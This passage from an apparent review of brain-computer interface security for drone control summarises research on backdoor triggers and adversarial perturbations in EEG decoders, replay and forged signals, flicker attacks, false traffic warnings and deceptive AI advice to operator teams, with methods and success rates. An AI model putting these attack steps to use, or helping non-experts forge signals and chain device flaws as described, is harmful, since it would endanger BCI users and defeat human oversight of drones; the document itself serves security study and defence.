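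Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. An attacker needs EEG from the particular user, or at least a pattern that transfers from someone else. For the P300 speller, the attacker also has to know when the flashes occur, because the user quickly regained control if the pattern arrived late. The SSVEP patterns still worked fairly well when delayed, so a drone steered by flickering targets would be easier to attack in this respect than one with a P300 menu.

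### A pulse that opens a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in a model during training, that a secret trigger later activates. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020; journal version 2023), Meng, Huang and colleagues planted what they describe as the first backdoor in an EEG decoder. Their trigger is a train of brief, regular pulses that resembles ordinary electrical interference.

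The attacker takes some normal recordings, adds the pulses, labels them all with the desired class, and puts them in the training set. The decoder learns to associate the pulses with that class. After that, anyone who can add the pulses to a signal can make the decoder output that class, while the decoder works as usual on signals without them.

One of their tests used EEG from people who were watching a P300 speller. The decoder had to tell from each person's brain response whether the speller had just shown the right letter or a wrong one. The planted recordings, equal in number to a tenth of the training set, came from one person, and all carried the label for a right letter. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For EEGNet, they found:

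| Pulse height, compared with the EEG's normal variation | Attack success rate | Accuracy on normal signals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 16.61 per cent | 0.673 |
| 20 per cent | 76.80 per cent | 0.655 |
| 30 per cent | 90.83 per cent | 0.653 |

The poisoned decoder scored about the same on normal signals as one trained on clean data, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. On the clean decoder, the pulses had a success rate of at most 8.87 per cent. At the strongest setting, the poisoned decoder responded to the trigger far more reliably than it classified normal signals, of which it got only about two in three right.

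The task is relevant to drones because some designers want a machine to undo its last action when it detects an error-related potential, a brain response that occurs when a person notices a mistake. A backdoor like this one would prevent the drone from detecting this response in its operator.

For motor imagery, the attack needed much stronger pulses. It succeeded against EEGNet 86.56 per cent of the time when the pulses were one and a half times the EEG's normal variation, but only 14.42 per cent of the time when they were a third of that height. The most resistant decoder in this test was an older statistical method, against which the strongest pulses succeeded 37.51 per cent of the time. However, its accuracy in choosing between two movements was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so its resistance doesn't mean much. In *AERIAL* (2026), a study of attacks on decoders compressed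 to run on small devices, pruning 70 per cent of EEGNet's connections reduced its accuracy on clean signals to about 26 per cent in a four-way choice, which is also close to guessing. The study treats this as over-compression rather than robustness.

The pulses are more practical than the earlier patterns. Meng and colleagues shifted them in time by random amounts in the planted recordings, so the trigger worked without the attacker knowing when a signal began. They also considered a common processing step that subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one, which would erase pulses that were identical everywhere. This step resembles the common-mode rejection proposed against radio attacks. When they put the pulses on only 10% to 30% of the electrodes, the attack generally worked about as well or better.

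### Tampering with the filter

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, moved the attack into the signal processing. Besides removing noise, some filters combine the electrodes, for example to bring out activity on one side of the head. The researchers computed a filter W that replaces each electrode's signal with a slightly altered mixture of all of them. They searched for the W that maximises

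L(Wx, y) − α · (average squared difference between Wx and x)

The first term rewards wrong answers, and the second penalises visible changes to the signal. A larger α makes the attack harder to see but less effective, so they looked for the largest α that still reduced the decoder's accuracy to chance.

On motor imagery recordings from the nine people in the universal-perturbation study, the filters cut EEGNet's accuracy from 66 to 25 per cent and left the three other decoders between 25 and 26 per cent. The filters also transferred more reliably than Liu and colleagues' patterns. When the researchers computed a filter on one neural network and used it on another, with recordings from people neither network had been trained on, accuracy fell to between 25 and 27 per cent for every combination.

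They also used a filter as a backdoor trigger, this time a random one that needed no optimisation. With 5 per cent of the training set altered, the attack's success rate was mostly above 90 per cent, and accuracy on normal signals hardly changed. The success rate was lower for some decoders trained on a single person. When the task was to recognise that a user had noticed an error, EEGNet's backdoor worked 92 per cent of the time after training on many people, but only 46 per cent after training on one. The researchers attribute this to having less training data. If they are right, a drone decoder calibrated only on its own pilot would be somewhat harder to poison than one trained on a large shared collection, at least with the same percentage of altered recordings.

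### Newer decoders

Researchers still use EEGNet, which dates from 2018, as a test case. *AERIAL* attacks it, and *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) uses it as a baseline for a new decoder. Other researchers have moved to EEG foundation models, large networks that learn general features of brain signals from many people's recordings. Others then adapt these models to particular tasks. Developers often publish the encoder, which turns EEG into features. Whoever adapts it can keep the adapted model private, and might expect this secrecy to protect it.

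*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) shows that keeping a decoder private does not fully protect it. The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but never sees or queries the private decoder. The attacker runs the recordings through the encoder and averages the features of each class, such as "left hand" or "feet". The attacker then calculates a loss from the distances between a new signal's features and these averages, and uses it to apply the fast gradient sign method through the encoder. The attacker also rescales the features so that those that vary most within a class don't dominate.

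The researchers tested the attack on motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection, with three general-purpose encoders. It lowered average accuracy from 65.6 to 41.4 per cent, while random noise lowered it only to 63.7. The attack overturned 60 per cent of the private decoder's correct answers if its developers had only added a final layer to the public encoder, and 28 per cent if they had retrained the whole network.

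A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, is the closest to what a drone would use, because its developers trained it specifically for motor imagery. It was the most accurate on that task and among the worst affected. The table compares it with older decoders on recordings of the same nine people. Each decoder was trained on the person it was tested on. Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy.

| Attack | Decoder | Clean signals | Random change | Computed change |
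|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation (Liu and colleagues) | EEGNet | 61 | 47 | 25 |
| Universal perturbation (Liu and colleagues) | ShallowCNN | 74 | 68 | 25 |
| Altered filter (Meng and colleagues) | EEGNet | 66 | 66 | 25 |
| Public-encoder attack (Cong and colleagues) | CBraMod, fully retrained | 56 | 56 | 49 |
| Public-encoder attack (Cong and colleagues) | MIRepNet, fully retrained | 70 | 70 | 11 |

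The rows are only roughly comparable because each study prepared the signals differently and allowed changes of a different size. The random filter in the third row may also have altered the signals less than the computed one. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that a decoder is safe because it is newer. CBraMod held up well once fully retrained, but it fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent when its developers' encoder was left unchanged and only the final layer was new. Much of this evidence on motor imagery also comes from just nine people.

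MIRepNet's accuracy of 11 per cent is well below chance. A fixed pattern that makes a decoder repeat one answer cannot push accuracy that low. Cong and colleagues did it by computing a new perturbation for every signal, using the complete signal and the correct answer, which brings back the timing problem that universal perturbations had solved. Their result shows that an attacker does not need the private decoder, but not that anyone could carry out this attack on a live BCI.

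The attack on the general-purpose encoders still lowered motor imagery accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points when the 20 recordings per class came from a single person in a different collection, recorded with different equipment from the target's data. Training a decoder on attacked signals can make it more robust, though *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) notes that this usually reduces its accuracy on clean signals.

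### How an attacker would get in

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can alter the decoder's input or its training data, and the researchers are fairly open about this. An attacker who can alter the input could simply replace it, which takes far less mathematics than designing a small perturbation. In their pulse study, Meng and colleagues call the earlier attacks, including their own group's, "mostly theoretical". They point out that the attacker would have to insert something between the signal processing and the decoder, which may be parts of a single program, and add a different pattern to each electrode's signal at the right moment.

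To address this, they used the pulse, which an attacker could in principle add while the headset is recording. But they too added it to existing recordings on a computer, and left a hardware version for later work. The filter attack needs no inserted component, but the attacker must be able to change the filter, which also requires access to the software. The MIT radio experiment later showed that someone can send a false signal to the electrodes from outside, but it didn't use a computed perturbation or a planted trigger.

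Combining the two could let the attacker use less power or stand further away, because the amplifier's squared term means that a false wave a tenth as large needs a radio wave only about a third as strong. But radio offers little control over what each electrode receives, and patterns that were the same on every electrode did poorly against some decoders. Backdoor pulses would suit radio better because their timing doesn't matter, although average subtraction would remove them if they reached every electrode equally.

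Keeping the perturbation small also helps an attacker who is already inside the system. Software that checks signal quality might reject a crude replacement of the EEG, whereas Zhang and colleagues' patterns are barely visible in plots of the signal or its frequencies. Low visibility matters less with a drone than with a medical recording, because the drone's operator watches the aircraft, not the EEG.

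Access to training data is arguably the most realistic of these assumptions. Meng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could help collect the data, or publish a poisoned dataset and wait for others to use it. They add that developers seldom look at raw EEG, and that it's hard to tell by eye whether a recording is genuine. Regular recalibration would give such an attacker repeated chances to poison the data. But the attacker still has to deliver the trigger during a flight, and no experiment has covered both poisoning and trigger delivery on a working BCI.

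Recorded data is also limited as evidence because it can't show how a user would react to an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose speller keeps writing the wrong letters would probably stop using it. They reply that an attacker could wait for a critical moment, and that the user of a wheelchair, an exoskeleton or a car might notice too late. This is plausible, but none of their experiments tested it.

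### What a wrong class would do to a drone

An attack's effect on the drone depends on which command is assigned to each of the decoder's classes. If imagining left-hand movement means "turn left" and imagining foot movement means "descend", a universal perturbation that makes the decoder always output one of these classes would keep the drone turning or descending. This would continue even when the operator noticed and imagined the movement for the opposite command. An attack like Cong and colleagues', which causes nearly every signal to be misclassified without controlling which wrong class results, would instead make the drone fly erratically. Under direct control, either attack could cause a crash within seconds if the drone were near the ground or an obstacle.

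Under shared control, a targeted attack is more useful. A P300 menu with "land", "return" and "follow" works like the speller with fewer options, and the drone would fly the chosen task with no sign of an attack.

Two ordinary precautions against misread commands may not help much against deliberate attacks. Cerebionics wants its software to do nothing when the decoder's confidence is low. This is sensible against noise, but Liu and colleagues' method for targeted attacks adjusts the pattern to make the decoder as confident as possible in the attacker's choice. The P300 results show that asking for the same command several times has a similar flaw if the attacker can add the pattern every time. Repetition would help more against an attacker who gets only one brief opportunity.

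A pre-flight check can also miss a backdoor. The operator could test every command, see the decoder perform normally, and take off with the trigger still unused. After a crash, an investigator who tested the decoder on clean recordings would find it as accurate as before.

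## Replayed and forged brain signals in a simulated wheelchair and robot arm

In a replay attack, the attacker sends the decoder a recording of an operator giving a command, which should produce the same command. The attacker may not need a computed perturbation or a backdoor. In *NERVE Attacks*, Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues (2026) list replay as one of five classes of attack on BCIs. They used replayed and forged signals to take over a computer game in which players steer a wheelchair and a robot arm by thought.

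The team released the paper as a preprint on 8 September 2026, before peer review. Three days later, team member Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, published an informal note, *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The five classes and the main findings come from the preprint's abstract, and the details of the game come from his note.

### Five classes of attack

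In neuro-mimetic forgery, the attacker synthesises a plausible brain signal that the decoder accepts, without using any data from the operator. Motor imagery produces a one-sided dip in the signal that is hard to imitate with a single radio transmitter. The attacker can forge this dip more easily over the link from the headset to the computer, because the data there contains a separate value for each electrode.

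Evasion via desynchronization shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so that the features the decoder relies on fall outside the time window it examines. The damage should depend on the kind of signal. Zhang and colleagues' P300 speller flashed a row or column every 0.175 seconds, so a delay of that length would make the response to one flash seem to follow the next. Because the flashes come in random order, the evidence would be spread over several rows and columns, and the speller would probably write a wrong letter, but not one the attacker had chosen. A motor imagery decoder that measures band power over five seconds would be affected much less, since a shift of a fifth of a second replaces only 4 per cent of the window. Madhavapeddy says there is no published protection against this class of attack.

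Replay-based hijacking is a replay attack over the wireless link, carried out without the operator knowing.

Vein tapping covers ordinary security flaws in the equipment that carries and processes the brain signal. Madhavapeddy lists unencrypted radio links, missing authentication, decoder files that any account on the computer can read, and software development kits with memory errors. One such error is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can take over the program.

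Embedded backdoors are hidden rules like the one Meng and colleagues planted with pulses. The NERVE triggers imitate eye blinks, muscle twitches or mains interference, which are all common in normal EEG. The abstract reports a "stealth-effectiveness spectrum" among BCI backdoors, which presumably means that the best-disguised triggers are not the most reliable. Meng and colleagues' pulses showed a similar trade-off, since the fainter ones often failed. An operator's own blinks could also set off a blink trigger. Duan and colleagues' pilots blinked to switch between two ways of steering their quadcopter, so they might expose such a backdoor early in the flight.

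The team found 17 new attacks specific to brain signals, using EEGle, a framework they wrote for analysing BCI security with the help of AI. In the abstract, they call the five classes "orthogonal", or independent of one another, but an attacker can combine them. For example, an attacker can get recordings to replay from an unencrypted link, or use a readable decoder file to get the white-box access needed to compute a perturbation exactly. Madhavapeddy says the paper shows several such chains, which often take less than 10 milliseconds. A headset that takes 250 samples a second records only two or three in that time, so the figure presumably covers the attacker's computing time and not the time until the decoder outputs a command.

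### Vulnerabilities in consumer headsets

Three NERVE authors had studied the security of such equipment before. In *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Tarkhani, Qendro and colleagues (2022) attacked devices from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI and found more than 300 vulnerabilities across six main attack routes. They warn that such attacks can leak brain data or, at worst, let a remote attacker control whatever the BCI operates.

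It is hard to tell from this count how easily someone could take over another person's drone. A single flaw may be harmless until an attacker combines it with another, and the total includes flaws that expose data as well as any that allow control. Manufacturers may also have fixed some of them since 2022. Still, the study makes the attacks on decoders look more practical, because it is fairly reasonable to assume that an attacker could alter the decoder's input on equipment with hundreds of flaws.

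Attackers can also target the computer that receives the signal. López Bernal and colleagues list attacks on its local network that let an outsider read or change its traffic, several of which give devices false information about where to send data. The attacker doesn't need to be near the headset. The concern extends beyond consumer products. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the risks for medical BCIs and makes recommendations to device manufacturers.

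### Fake P300 waves

An earlier experiment, by a team that included some of the researchers behind the López Bernal survey, tested how much an attacker needs to know to forge a brain response. Two people in their early twenties wore an eight-electrode OpenBCI headset and watched a series of images, one every quarter of a second. One image in five was familiar and meant to evoke a P300. The researchers then added noise to the recordings to try to make decoders detect a P300 after the unfamiliar images too.

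The researchers added noise at two points. Noise in the raw EEG represented physical interference at the headset, and noise added after filtering represented malicious software on the computer. Both were digital simulations. The researchers also considered four hypothetical attackers, each of whom knew more than the last.

Before the attack, the best of five decoders scored 0.79 on the unfamiliar images. The researchers call this score an AUC, which measures how well a decoder separates two classes, but they calculated it from only one class, so it has no meaning as an AUC. They interpret it as roughly the share of unfamiliar images that the decoder handled correctly. The table, which is best read the same way, shows how much each attack reduced that decoder's score, as a percentage of the original.

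| What the attacker knows | Noise in the raw EEG | Noise after processing |
|---|---|---|
| That the headset has a wireless link | 1 | 4 |
| Also what a P300 generally looks like | 3 | 10 |
| Also how this system records and processes EEG | 12 | 41 |
| Also the decoder's design and outputs | 22 | 74 |

Knowing what a P300 looks like helped the attacker only a little. Knowing the particular system helped more, because the attacker could then time the false wave to an image and keep it small enough that the software did not discard it as an artefact. An attacker who could also see the decoder's output kept adjusting the noise until the decoder found a P300 every time.

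Two participants are too few to tell how well this would work on other people. An attacker also couldn't choose from a P300 menu by producing a false P300 after every image, and would have to produce it after one option only, as Zhang and colleagues did with their speller.

### Eight seconds in a computer game

CYBATHLON is an international competition, organised by ETH Zurich, in which people with disabilities perform everyday tasks using assistive devices. Its BCI event is a computer game. A 2024 article from the Technical University of Munich describes three tasks in which players, known as pilots, steer a wheelchair avatar through a room, position a virtual robot arm at an ice cream machine and hold it there for a certain time, and find and click an icon on a screen. The University of Bath's *Bath team uses mind control to win international athletics competition* describes one pilot who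 controls an avatar by imagining hand and arm movements.

According to Madhavapeddy, the NERVE team hijacked all three tasks in about eight seconds, using raw replay, synthesised EEG and "augmented replay". He does not define augmented replay, but in machine learning augmentation means making slightly altered copies of data, so the team probably replayed modified recordings. The team also knew the game well, since one of the authors, Isabel Tscherniak, belonged to the Munich student group that entered the 2024 competition.

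The wheelchair and the robot arm exist only on a screen, though Madhavapeddy writes that a misclassification tipping the arm over shows the physical stakes. He says the game has three tasks, but CYBATHLON had teams solve six in a round in February 2024, so the demonstration may have covered only some of them.

Neither the abstract nor the note states whether anyone was wearing a headset and trying to play during the attack. Madhavapeddy's description of replay implies that the attacker was within radio range and that the receiving software did not check who sent the signal. A forged signal requires no earlier recording, but it still has to reach the decoder.

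The two accounts also don't specify how the team counted success. Eight seconds might be the time needed to issue one wrong command, control one whole task or complete all three. Gismelbari and colleagues' decoder needed five to eight seconds of EEG for each command. A decoder with a similar pace would output only one command in eight seconds, so the figure fits seizing the controls better than completing a task. The difference matters for the ice machine because a single wrong command can tip the arm over, whereas completing the task requires holding it in the right place. Without the number of attempts and failures, nobody can compare the result with the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on their spellers.

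### Why a replayed signal is hard to reject

As long as a decoder's weights and settings stay the same, the same stretch of EEG gives the same command. An attacker can pick recordings that worked, so a replay may be more reliable than the operator. If a decoder is right 75 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the operator's chance of getting four commands in a row through correctly is

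0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

An attacker with four successful recordings could get all four through nearly every time.

Many of the checks that might expose a forged signal do not help against replay. A replayed recording has natural background noise and a realistic pattern across the electrodes because a real brain produced it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) examines weaknesses in systems that recognise people by their EEG. Such a system might reject a synthetic signal made without the operator's data, but a replayed signal has all the operator's individual traits. It also fits the decoder, which the developers calibrated on that person's signals. After a crash, an investigator could find the operator's own brain activity in the log, and the operator would appear to have ordered the manoeuvre.

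A replayed EEG signal is wrong only in its timing, and the EEG itself contains no record of when the brain produced it. The headset can add that information, for example by putting a protected counter in each data packet, but this would not stop an attacker who had taken over the headset or the receiving computer.

Software that stored earlier signals could detect an exact copy by searching them for a match. The brain's background activity changes constantly, so a person who imagines the same movement twice will not produce the same values twice. Augmented replay could evade this search by altering the copy slightly. The altered copy can still produce the same command because a useful decoder has to tolerate natural variation in its user's signals.

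How well a replay works also depends on the type of BCI. A recorded motor imagery signal can work at any moment, and an SSVEP recording works as long as each flicker rate stays assigned to the same command. A P300 interface has some protection because its options flash in random order. The responses in an old recording follow the old order, so they would not consistently match any one option when the order changes. An attacker would have to cut out single responses and insert each one after the right flash, which requires knowing the new order.

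### What generative AI changes

*NERVE Attacks* reports in its abstract that generative AI lowers the barrier for attackers who are not experts. Madhavapeddy goes further, saying that large language models remove the need for any neuroscience expertise because they readily supply the physiological details of a forged motor imagery signal. This is plausible, since those details are in the published literature. But neither source compares beginners with and without AI help, so the size of the effect is unclear.

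In the fake P300 experiment, knowledge of the target system mattered far more than knowledge of neuroscience, which suggests that neuroscience may not be an attacker's main obstacle. A language model cannot supply details of the target system from textbooks, though it may help an attacker obtain them. Madhavapeddy points out that the models that help forge a signal can also scan software for flaws. In April 2026 he wrote that with Anthropic's model Mythos, AI could chain vulnerabilities across devices on its own. If he is right, AI may help attackers more by getting them into the system than by teaching them to imitate brain signals.

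Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws before attackers do. The NERVE team is providing EEGle to other developers so they can test their own devices, although an attacker could presumably learn from it too.

### From the game to an aircraft

The NERVE team's demonstration did not involve a drone, unlike Armengol-Urpi and colleagues' radio experiment, but much of the equipment that the NERVE attacks target is the same whatever machine is being controlled. Agnessa Pedersen says in Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) that it makes no difference to her company's platform whether it connects to a drone, a ground vehicle or command-and-control software. A decoder that accepts a replayed "left" in a game would also accept it when connected to an aircraft, unless the developers had added other checks.

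A replay attacker may not have to get as close as the MIT team did, because the target is the computer's receiver, which is designed to pick up data by radio. But the real headset keeps transmitting, so the attacker would probably have to block its data or get between the headset and the computer. Otherwise the software would receive two conflicting streams, which could disrupt control without giving the attacker command of the drone.

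Under direct control, replaying a long sequence of recordings would steer the drone poorly, because the commands suited its position and speed when the operator first gave them. Wind or a different starting point would soon take the drone off the intended path. The attacker would do better to watch the drone and choose recordings one at a time. Under shared control, the attacker would need to replay only a single "land" or "return" command.

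Calibration sessions are especially useful to an eavesdropper because the software usually prompts the operator to imagine specific movements, and anyone who knows the order of the prompts can label the recordings by command. Recalibration may make old recordings fit the decoder less well, but if the link is unencrypted, the attacker can record the new session too.

Military headsets may well have better protection than the consumer devices in the 2022 study, though no security test of one seems to have been published. The game resembles the wheelchairs and prosthetic limbs that Madhavapeddy mentions more than it resembles a drone. A drone pilot is usually at a distance when the drone obeys a false command, while a wheelchair user is sitting in the chair and may have no way to stop it except through the same decoder.

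## Misleading the operator through stimuli, displays and AI advice

An attacker can manipulate what the operator sees without tampering with the headset, the decoder or the radio links. If a false warning convinces the operator that another aircraft is close, the operator will think "land", the decoder will read the command correctly, and the drone will land. Strictly speaking, control integrity is intact because the drone did what the operator intended, but oversight has failed because the operator judged the situation from false information.

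Disturbing a stimulus leaves the operator's intention intact but makes the brain response that should convey it wrong or too weak to read. Against SSVEP control, an attacker could choose which wrong command is sent by swapping the flicker rates of "left" and "right". The operator might not notice, because similar rates are hard to tell apart by eye. Motor imagery needs no external stimulus, so it is less clear that a disturbed picture would affect it.

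### Flicker in a game of Pong

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022), in *Adversarial Stimuli*, tested this on seven people who played Pong by motor imagery, wearing a 14-electrode consumer headset. The players imagined throwing a ball with the right hand to move the paddle up, and kicking one with the right leg to move it down. In a warm-up version, the ball stayed still and they had 15 seconds to move the paddle in a given direction, for up to 12 points. In the full game, they played an automated opponent for up to three minutes. The attack made the paddle and ball flicker at 20 Hz at random intervals.

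All seven people scored lower with the flicker in both versions. The average fell from 6.3 to 3.7 points in the warm-up and from 17.1 to 8 in the full game. A test on both versions together gave p = 0.0003. That test counts each person twice, but a cruder check points the same way. If the flicker had no effect and each player was as likely to improve as to get worse, the chance of all seven doing worse in the full game would be

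(1/2)⁷ = 1/128

The researchers don't report the order of play. If everyone played the normal version first, fatigue may account for part of the drop.

They also conclude that the flicker did more harm under stress, meaning the time pressure of the full game, but this result is less secure. They define a player's loss as the fall in score divided by the normal score, yet for the warm-up they divided by the maximum of 12, which made those losses look smaller. Applying their formula to both gives an average loss of 41 per cent in the warm-up and 51 per cent in the full game, a difference just short of statistical significance (t ≈ 1.9, where 1.94 was needed).

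Scores also fell in the warm-up, when nobody had to follow a ball, so the flicker probably did more than make the ball harder to follow. Upadhayay and Behzadan expected the flicker to produce a 20 Hz rhythm in the EEG but did not find one. Instead, the brain's own alpha and beta rhythms weakened, including the rhythm that dips when a person imagines a movement. If that rhythm is already weak, it can dip less, which leaves the decoder less to detect. The researchers doubt that distraction was the cause, because the ratio of beta to alpha power, which they take as a sign of attention, rose. That ratio measures attention only indirectly, so distraction still seems a reasonable explanation.

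In the experiment, the attacker reduced signal quality, which made the paddle harder to control, but could not choose what the paddle did. A drone pilot under the same attack would probably see more missed and wrong commands. The researchers suggest that an attacker without access to the computer could get the same effect by making the room lamps flicker, but they only tested flicker inside the game.

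### A warning about an aircraft that was not there

Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio through ADS-B. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report an aircraft that doesn't exist. Some drones have receivers that warn their pilots of nearby traffic. In a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones*, Alhaddad (2021) examined how people react to a false traffic warning.

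Fifty people, 39 of them inexperienced, flew a simulated drone with a game controller. They had to carry a donor organ across Tallinn to a hospital, and they knew that a delay could kill the patient. About three and a half minutes after take-off, they saw a warning that an aircraft was approaching and that they should land immediately. It appeared twice more, at 30-second intervals. A script on the computer displayed the warning, without any radio attack. The participants learned only afterwards that it was false.

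Of the 41 people in the analysis, 20 landed and 21 flew on to the hospital. Alhaddad excluded one person who landed before the first warning, and eight who flew on but said the scenario was too unrealistic to show what they would really do. Including those eight lowers the share who landed from 49 to 41 per cent.

The split followed nationality almost exactly. All 17 Estonians landed, but only 3 of the 24 other participants did. Flying experience made no clear difference, and the thesis contains no tested explanation for the split. The overall share who landed depends heavily on who took part, so it is not a good estimate for drone pilots in general.

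Participants who landed said that the system had told them to, or that they feared a collision. Those who flew on said that the mission mattered more, or that the drone's camera showed no other aircraft. The people who relied on the camera had checked the warning against a second source, but those who put the mission first might have ignored a real warning too. No one gave suspicion of an attack as a reason.

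False warnings can also do harm after the operator stops believing them. In an experiment by Matthew Smith and colleagues, which Alhaddad summarises, 30 pilots in an aircraft simulator received collision alerts about aircraft that did not exist. Twenty-six turned down the alert system's sensitivity and 11 switched it off, which would have left them with less warning of a real aircraft.

The Tallinn participants wore an EEG headband, but its recordings were too unreliable to analyse and were not used to fly the drone. The results therefore describe an operator's judgement without a BCI. A BCI pilot might do worse, because imagining a movement or staring at a flickering target leaves less attention for checking the camera, but nobody seems to have tested this.

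### Wrong advice to a team

When several operators share an AI adviser, one piece of bad advice can mislead them all. Baker, Hinton and colleagues studied this in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Seventeen people in virtual reality looked down from a simulated self-flying drone and had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker on the object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Dim light made the task harder in half of the blocks.

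The participants also wore EEG caps. For each person, the researchers trained a classifier that produced an answer and a confidence score from the first 0.8 seconds of EEG after the marker appeared. The team members never met, because the researchers formed the teams afterwards by combining the recorded answers on a computer for every possible group of two, four, six or eight people. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for teams of eight in dim light.

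| How the team decided | All AI advice | Wrong AI advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4 | 42.6 |
| Votes weighted by reported confidence | 91.1 | 54.4 |
| EEG answers weighted by EEG confidence | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| Reported confidence and EEG combined | 93.3 | 63.2 |
| Reaction time, reported confidence and EEG combined | 92.8 | 59.7 |
| Best member alone | 91.0 | 82.6 |

When the advice was wrong, the average person was right only 43.5 per cent of the time. Voting cannot correct this, because it tends to strengthen whichever answer most members already favour. Pairs scored 46.5 per cent, and larger teams did slightly worse.

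When the AI misled people, confidence estimated from EEG remained more reliable than reported confidence. Even people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues give no result for reaction time alone under wrong advice, so the evidence on it is indirect, but adding it to the other two measures lowered accuracy from 63.2 to 59.7 per cent. The best member of each team was far more accurate than any of the methods, though a real team may not know in advance who that is.

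These figures come from less data than the study's 11.7 million simulated decisions suggest. Majority votes were right 99.0 per cent of the time with correct advice and 42.6 per cent with wrong advice. Since they were right 89.4 per cent of the time overall, the AI must have been wrong about 17 per cent of the time, or on roughly 25 of the 150 objects shown in dim light. The right-hand column therefore comes from 17 people's reactions to about 25 objects. The EEG result may also be too favourable, because the researchers seem to have scored each classifier partly on recordings they had trained it on.

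Baker and colleagues suggest that the AI influences people after the brain has already registered the object. About a quarter of a second after the marker appeared, signals from the back of the head differed between targets and other objects, even when the person then gave the wrong answer. They propose using such signals as a check that could prompt a team to reconsider.

This might help against bad advice about something the operator can see, but not against a false picture, which the brain would register as accurately as a true one. An attacker who could inject signals into the headset, as the MIT team did, might also be able to forge the second opinion. The study's evidence is about team decisions in virtual reality, and no participant steered a drone.

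### What an operator can notice

The operator has to compare the intended movement with the one on the screen to notice that a drone has departed from a command. If an attacker controls the screen, the drone can turn left while the screen shows the right turn the operator commanded. Watching the screen more carefully would not reveal the deviation, and software that detects error-related potentials would miss it too, because the operator has not noticed an error.

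Laboratory work suggests that BCI users rely mostly on the screen to tell whether they are in control. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), 15 people tried to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping a hand, and said after each attempt whether they had felt in control. In some attempts the cursor moved at random. Participants still reported feeling in control in 39 per cent of these attempts on average, mostly when the cursor happened to go the right way. Once the analysis accounted for what the screen showed, the quality of the brain signals explained almost nothing about the answers.

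Delays of less than a second between the decoded signal and the cursor's movement made no measurable difference either. A drone flying at ten metres per second could travel almost ten metres during such a delay. An attacker who slightly delayed the video might therefore get the operator to steer by an outdated picture without noticing.

Bashford and Mehring (2015), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, told 36 people in EEG caps that they could close a virtual hand by imagining it closing. But the EEG was not connected, and the hand closed at random in 80 per cent of attempts. Twenty-nine people reported feeling in control. Eight participants later watched the hand again knowing that they had no control over it, and none of them reported the illusion.

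So believing that the system works, and often seeing it succeed, can be enough to make people feel in control. However, the virtual hand only had to close or stay open. False video of a flight would have to respond convincingly to every new command, which would give a pilot more chances to spot a mistake. This is much harder than displaying a false warning.

Showing the operator a false picture of the flight may also affect their brain signals. *Mine Works Better*, a study of motor imagery in virtual reality, cites an earlier finding that feedback exaggerating people's success helped weak performers but made strong ones less successful afterwards. If that applies to flying, an attacker could worsen a skilled pilot's signals by making flights look more successful than they are.

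A second source of information makes deception harder. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes a paralysed man whose brain implant moved his hand by electrically stimulating the muscles, while he watched a virtual hand placed over the real one. He consistently denied causing the movement when both hands did the opposite of what the decoder had read, but his answers were mixed when only one of them did.

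A wheelchair user can feel the chair turn the wrong way, but a remote drone pilot usually has only the screen. To oversee the flight, the pilot needs a second view of the aircraft that does not pass through the same equipment, such as a report from a colleague who can see it. In Tallinn, the camera provided this second view for the participants who checked it, but an attacker who controlled both the warning and the camera picture could have made the two match.

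### Whether operators blame themselves

If the picture is honest, the operator will see the drone do something wrong, but may not suspect an attack. Suppose a decoder misreads 25 per cent of genuine commands and an attacker replaces 1 per cent of all commands with wrong ones. The share of wrong commands caused by the attacker is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.04

An operator who blamed every wrong command on ordinary error would be right 96 per cent of the time. If the decoder misread only 1 per cent of commands, the attacker would cause about half of the wrong ones, and the operator would have much more reason to suspect an attack.

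Ordinary errors can come from the user or the machine, and BCI users often cannot tell which. *Human Factors in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes this problem for users in general. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* describes it for stroke patients, who do not know whether they imagined a movement correctly or whether they triggered the device. Their systems typically detect 70 to 90 per cent of intended movements.

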